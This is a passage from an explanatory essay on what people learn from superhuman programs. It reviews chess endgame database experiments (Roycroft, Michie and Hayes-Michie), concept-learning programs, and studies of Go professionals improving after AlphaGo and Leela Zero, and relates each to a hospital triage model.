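| Apartment prices | A short formula helped | Not tested | Seeing the formula made people worse |

The mugshot viewers' prediction scores may not carry over to real faces, because the viewers judged pairs that the researchers had made to differ in the features the model relied on. In a real pair, one defendant might be tidy with a thin face and the other untidy with a heavy face, and the viewer would need to know how much each feature counts. Testing the trained viewers on real mugshots would show whether they could beat the 51.4% that untrained people scored.

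The second test matters most when the computer is down, and the kitchen game comes closest to it. The players made every move themselves, with no program to consult. The novice tutors who followed steps drawn from expert replies were in much the same position. But both groups still had the advice in front of them when the researchers measured the benefit, and nobody checked whether they still had the skill a month later.

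### Choosing what people see

The people who learned something in these experiments saw very little of what the models could have produced. The mugshot viewers saw 50 pairs from a set of 100, and the kitchen players got one sentence. The dermatologists worked through thousands of images after removing those with visible flaws, but a reader gets a list of ten main differences.

Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people put the results into words, because researchers who look at ambiguous pictures can see whatever they hope to find. Three assistants who knew nothing about the results sorted the viewers' comments into categories, and a comment counted only if two of them agreed on where it belonged. This protects against one person imagining a feature, but it also favours features that many people already have a word for. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that the procedure can't produce a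 concept that people don't yet understand. If the triage model relied on some subtle pattern of ten findings, viewers might learn to recognise it but be unable to describe it.

In the kitchen experiments, the best tip depended on the players' mistakes as well as on the perfect strategy, and a program that based its tips only on what the perfect player did most often chose badly. For triage, this suggests recording the nurses' own decisions first and finding the patients on whom they and the model disagree. The nurses already know that chest pain with sweating is urgent, so telling them again would waste their time, even if the rule fits the model well.

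Finding a substitute for $Q^*$ would be harder. The kitchen program could calculate how many extra steps each mistake added, but the triage model returns only an urgency level, which doesn't measure how much harm a wrong decision would do. The hospital would have to estimate that harm from its patients' outcomes.

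## What chess and Go players learned from programs they could question

Some chess and Go players have spent months or years with a program that plays far better than they do and that they can query as often as they like, whereas the kitchen players had one tip and a few rounds to use it. Professional Go players must then play matches without the program, much as the nurses must work without the computer when it is down.

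### A perfect record of one chess ending

In the 1980s John Roycroft, who edited *EG*, a magazine about chess endings, set out to learn an ending in which White has a king and two bishops and Black has a king and a knight. Experts had generally assumed it was a draw. At Roycroft's suggestion, Kenneth Thompson computed a complete database for it, as he had for queen against rook. The database showed that White wins from all but a few positions.

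A program builds such a database backwards. It first marks every position that White has already won, then every position from which White can reach one of those in a single move. Next it marks those in which all of Black's moves lead to a marked position, and it continues in this way until it finds no more. This database covered about 250 million positions. For each one it gave all the best moves and the number of moves left to the end.

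Unlike a learned model, the database had no errors from training, and it did not have to approximate the world, because the rules of chess fully define its subject. A programming mistake could still make it wrong. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, say that the only known check is to build a second database from scratch and compare the two. If the database was correct, anyone who failed to learn from it failed because perfect answers can be hard to understand.

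Roycroft described the experiment in *Expert Against Oracle* (1988). He was a strong player but not a master. He had done well with databases before, playing another difficult ending, rook against knight, without a wrong move. From October 1984 he studied the two-bishop ending. He could use any aid he liked, but the only part of the database he could see was twelve sample lines that others had already extracted. He then won 8 of 10 test positions, at 38% of optimal efficiency. If efficiency means the fewest possible moves divided by the moves he took, a win that needed 40 moves would have taken him about 105.

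That result shows what a specialist could do with almost no access to the database. For the second part of the experiment, Roycroft had unlimited use of it. Michie and Hayes-Michie report no separate score for the second test, only an overall verdict that he could not master the whole ending but had achieved "at least partial mastery". So we can't tell how much the free questioning added to what he had already worked out.

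Roycroft's notes suggest where the difficulty lay. He divided one of the longest wins into five phases.

| Phase | What happens | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | About 12 |
| 2 | Black retreats to a well-known defensive position near a corner | About 14 |
| 3 | White reaches one of only four positions that force the black king out for good | About 8 |
| 4 | Black keeps trying to set up the same defence again and fails | Over 20 |
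| 5 | Black loses the knight | About 12 |

Most of these phases give a player a goal, as a method inside Michie's human window should. Roycroft described how the fourth phase began and ended, but he gave no goal for the twenty moves in between, where a player most needs one. He called the phase "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult" and wrote of its slowness and mystery.

### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

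Michie and Hayes-Michie next chose queen against two bishops, an ending they considered even harder. Roycroft wrote to thirteen masters and endgame specialists, four of them grandmasters. He sent them a single winning line of 71 moves, with perfect play by both sides, and asked them to describe its main features. He enclosed his own five phases as an example.

Only three replied. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought that the complexity of the problem had awed the rest, but a busy grandmaster may ignore a letter for duller reasons. The replies themselves are more informative:

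- The first expert saw no special phases, only some recurring features, such as the queen suddenly moving far away from the black pieces.
- The second found phases that ended at about moves 5, 24 and 60.
- The third found phases that ended at moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen.

All three experts studied the same perfect play, but each found a different structure in it. The second expert suspected that the structure came from the reader. People "'invent' phases and short manoeuvres, but are they really there?" This expert also thought that teachers would have to devise patterns, "real or imaginary", and that it wouldn't matter much if players then needed more moves than the computer. That is a sensible view of teaching, because a pattern that isn't really in the perfect play can still help somebody win.

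The same expert thought the most important thing players learned from the computer was simply that the queen can win, except against one defensive position that analysts had studied in the 1760s. A player who knows this will keep trying where she might once have agreed to a draw, even if she understands little of the winning method.

The masters did not question the database themselves, so their replies don't test the effect of free access. The second expert asked for more examples and pointed out that it would take "very many consecutive questions" to get the computer to show how to draw.

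### Agreeing on the goals

The report by Michie and Hayes-Michie also describes CIGOL, a learning program that invented concepts and asked a person to approve them. In one session, the user gave it two chess positions that were illegal because the kings stood diagonally next to each other. The white and black kings were on c4 and d5 in the first position and on c5 and d6 in the second, with the white rook on h1 in both.

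CIGOL first prompted the user to say whether every position with the kings on those two columns and the rook on h1 was illegal. The user answered no. CIGOL then paired the row numbers, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, and prompted the user to name the relation between the numbers in each pair. The user typed "adjacent", and after that the program could use the word in its rules.

The user already knew this concept, so the session taught no one anything new about chess. But every new term had to make sense to a person before it went into a rule. Quinlan's decision tree, which baffled a chess master, did not have to meet that requirement.

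In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009), Matej Guid and colleagues produced teaching material from a dialogue between an expert and a learning program. It covered the ending of bishop and knight against a lone king, which many good players find hard to win. The expert looked at a position, named a goal for White and gave reasons for it. The program learned a rule from both the position and the reasons. It then searched for positions where its rules worked badly and showed them to the expert, who corrected the goal or added another reason.

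The result was a short list of goals in order of priority, such as confining the king and driving it towards the correct corner. A player looks for the most advanced goal within reach and works out the few moves needed to get there. Guid and colleagues accepted that this takes more moves than the database would need. There is room for extra moves, because perfect play wins in at most 33 and the rules of chess allow 50 without a capture or a pawn move.

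Chess teachers who reviewed the instructions considered them useful for teaching. A test of pupils would be stronger evidence, because in Hase and Bansal's experiments people's opinions of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. Still, the list gives the player a next goal, which Roycroft's fourth phase lacked.

### Go players before and after AlphaGo

The evidence on Go covers far more people. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Players could study its moves, but they couldn't use the program. In October 2017 volunteers released Leela Zero, a free program of the same kind, and anyone with a good enough computer could ask it about any position.

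Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the gap between these two events to study how professionals learn. They collected 1.3 million moves that Korean professionals played between 2014 and early 2020. For each move they had Leela Zero choose its own move in the same position, then calculated

$$\Delta = V(\text{program's move}) - V(\text{player's move})$$

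where $V$ is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning after the move. If the program's move would leave the player with a 55% chance and her own leaves her with 52%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average was 3.52.

The score depends on the program's evaluations, so we need some reason to trust it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier version of the study, found that winners had smaller gaps than losers, at 3.43 points against 3.88. It also describes a 13-year-old professional who admitted using a program during an online match. Her average gap over the first 50 moves of that match was 1.02 points, compared with 2.35 in her other matches.

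The professionals' gap hardly changed after AlphaGo's victory. It fell clearly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in each player's first 50 moves. They played no better than before from move 51 to move 140.

Many things changed in Go during those years, so the researchers looked for players who had missed the new programs. South Korean men must serve 18 to 24 months in the military, where they have little time for study and no powerful computer. The gap for players in the military stayed roughly the same. The table shows how much more it changed for the other players, with ranges calculated from the study's standard errors.

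| Period, compared with the time before AlphaGo's match | Extra change in the gap (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| After the match, before Leela Zero | −0.076 | −0.34 to 0.18 |
| After Leela Zero | −0.278 | −0.46 to −0.09 |

Only the later change is statistically significant. But the first range includes −0.278, so this comparison doesn't rule out an equally large benefit from AlphaGo's games. The better evidence against an early benefit is that the players outside the military improved little over those months.

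Military service might itself make people play worse. To check this, the researchers looked at players who served in 2015, before any of these programs existed, and found no significant effect.

### Reasons or more answers?

Shin and colleagues conclude that players learned once they could see the program's "reasoning processes" and not just its moves. The software for studying with Leela Zero showed several candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the moves the program predicted would follow.

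This probably doesn't count as seeing the program's reasoning, because a winning chance of 54% comes without a reason and a predicted sequence is a series of further answers. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied professionals learning from the same kind of program and concluded in *The dual edges of AI* that the program "cannot explain why certain standard patterns are better".

The rival explanation is that players improved because they could ask their own questions. AlphaGo's published games, including 50 it played against itself, show only the positions that came up in them. If AlphaGo avoided an obvious move, players had to argue about why. With Leela Zero, a player could make the obvious move and see how the program replied and how much her chances had fallen. The obvious move and the program's preferred move form a counterfactual pair, and she could create such a pair for any mistake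 she didn't understand. The 2020 version of the study describes players using the software this way.

Other evidence favours this reading. GPT-4o found more rules when it chose its own queries than when it received somebody else's, and Geng and colleagues cite similar results for people. But players got Leela Zero's numbers, its predicted sequences and the freedom to question it all at once, so we can't use timing to separate their effects. An experiment could separate them by letting one group of players see only the program's best move, in any position they liked, while another group saw all the numbers and sequences, but only for a fixed set of games.

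Being able to question a program freely also isn't enough if its answers are poor. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) found that professionals' moves did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an older type of Go program. Players could practise against it as much as they liked, but it was rated just under 2,000 on the usual scale, while the best humans were rated about 3,800.

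Weaker programs can help weaker players. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) found in *Training with AI Competing Against Humans* that early chess computers improved people's results by standing in for scarce human opponents. According to Choi and colleagues, the players who benefited were weaker than the machines. But the computers didn't make typically human mistakes, so people who trained this way never learned to exploit those mistakes.

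### Who improved, and in which part of the game

The 2023 study by Choi and colleagues covers 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals from several countries, taken from the first thirty moves of games played between 2015 and 2019. Choi and colleagues date the change to February 2017, when an update made Leela, a program that preceded Leela Zero, stronger than the best humans. Before then, a professional's move was on average 2.47 points worse than the program's best. Afterwards, that gap shrank by 0.756 points, or about 30%.

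The improvement in Choi and colleagues' data was gradual. It was about 0.2 points in the first quarter after the release and grew by roughly another 0.12 each quarter. Most of it therefore came after Leela Zero, so the result conflicts less than it seems to with that of Shin and colleagues, who saw little change until October.

Players also chose the move the program rated best more often, as they would if they had learned from it. They made 33.7% fewer serious errors, meaning moves that lowered their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

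The gains differed between groups:

- **Age.** Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Against older opponents, their share of wins rose from 53.1% to 58.5%.
- **Skill.** Everyone gained, but weaker professionals gained slightly more. The largest improvement was 49.3% for the bottom fifth and 44.8% for the top tenth.
- **Country.** Players in China and South Korea improved more than players in Japan, where interest in the programs was lower.

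Choi and colleagues had no record of who used a program or for how long, so they took age and country as rough indicators of use. Older players used the programs too, so the difference between the age groups probably understates the effect. But young players may have been improving faster anyway, though the two groups showed no such difference before February 2017.

The benefit was concentrated in the opening, as Shin and colleagues also found. The younger players' advantage in improvement was 0.203 points when Choi and colleagues counted only the first 30 moves of the game and 0.050 when they counted the first 180. We can use these averages to estimate the advantage $x$ in moves 31 to 180:

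$$\frac{30 \times 0.203 + 150\,x}{180} = 0.050 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.02$$

The extra improvement in later moves was only about a tenth of that in the opening. Choi and colleagues suggest that players had most to learn in the opening, because it has the most possible moves and they had relied on convention. Shin and colleagues' figures cast doubt on this, since players fell furthest short of the program at about their own 31st to 60th moves. A simpler explanation is that openings recur, so an answer from last week's study may be useful in today's match, while the middle of a game is nearly always new.

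### Memorised or understood?

If repetition explains the gains, players may have learned a better list of moves and little else. The 2025 study by Choi and colleagues gives this some support. It covered standard patterns, the first eight moves that the two players make in a corner of the board. Go players have collected and taught these patterns for centuries. Between 2003 and 2016, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of those played, but the figure reached 37% after strong programs became available. The most popular new pattern, which had almost never appeared before, rose to 18.7%.

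The best players adopted the new patterns most. In 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the program's moves come without explanations, only an expert can see what they are for and how to follow them up. Their argument is plausible, but copying an opening more often doesn't prove that a player understands it better. The top players also had nobody else to learn from. And the quality of weaker professionals' moves improved slightly more, even though they copied less.

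Players also spent less time on the standard patterns and more on the later game. This looks like useful memorisation. Similarly, a nurse who no longer has to think about routine cases has more time for unusual ones.

A larger study looked for learning that memory can't explain. In 2023, Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 with KataGo, another strong program. The quality of play had hardly changed in 66 years, and then it rose. The researchers argue that players who had only memorised the program's moves would have improved only where they repeated them, and they report three results against this:

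1. About 60% of the moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
2. Moves 21 to 50 improved. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence of moves that had never occurred before in the data.
3. Players also gave better replies when an opponent first departed from the program's line.

These results make it unlikely that players had only memorised whole games, but they do less to rule out memorisation of single moves or local positions. The study software shows several good moves for each position, so a player who had memorised the second-best move would count as differing from the program. Many players also studied with Leela Zero, whose choices may differ from KataGo's. And a game that is new as a whole can still contain a corner position that the player has seen many times.

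The third result is the most persuasive because it resembles the test in which a nurse predicts cases she hasn't studied. But a well-prepared player would have asked the program about the common departures in advance. A stricter test would give professionals unusual middle-game positions they could not have prepared for, and compare those who had studied with a program with those who hadn't. Shin and colleagues' Korean data come closest to this and show no improvement after each player's fiftieth move.

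### What the Go records can show

All these studies compare periods, so anything else that changed at the same time could distort their results. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) give an example in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They measured how strongly the unsettled fights in a game depend on one another. They had KataGo estimate who would end up with each point on the board, added a stone at random and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. Repeating this many times gave a network of connections, which they reduced to a single number.

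By this measure, professionals' games began to grow more complicated in about 2008, long before any program could beat a professional. The rise was steepest after AlphaGo's match and then levelled off. Games were more complicated on average after 2016 than before, but someone who compared only those two averages would have wrongly credited AlphaGo with the whole change.

The improvement in move quality is harder to explain away. It followed decades with almost no change, and in the Korean data it did not appear among players in the military. Together with the rise in moves that match a program's first choice, this is good evidence that professionals learned from the programs and could apply those lessons without the programs' help. It is among the best evidence of its kind for any skill. But Cerioli and colleagues found that players still make more errors as fights build up in the middle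 of the game, so they got into complicated positions more often without fully mastering them.

Games also suit this kind of learning unusually well. Any position a player can set up on the board is a real one, whereas the triage form allows patients who can't exist. The programs are far stronger than any human, so a professional who disagrees with one is usually wrong and can safely treat its answer as a correction. The triage model performs well, but nobody has shown that it is better than the nurses, and it reflects the habits in one hospital's records.

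The greatest difference between Go and triage is the feedback. When a Go player doubts the program's advice, she can play her own move and see within seconds how a stronger opponent would punish it. The rules alone decide who has won. When a nurse changes her answer on the triage model, she finds out only what the model's output would have been. She has to wait for the patient's outcome to learn whether she was right, and she never sees what would have happened if she had decided differently.
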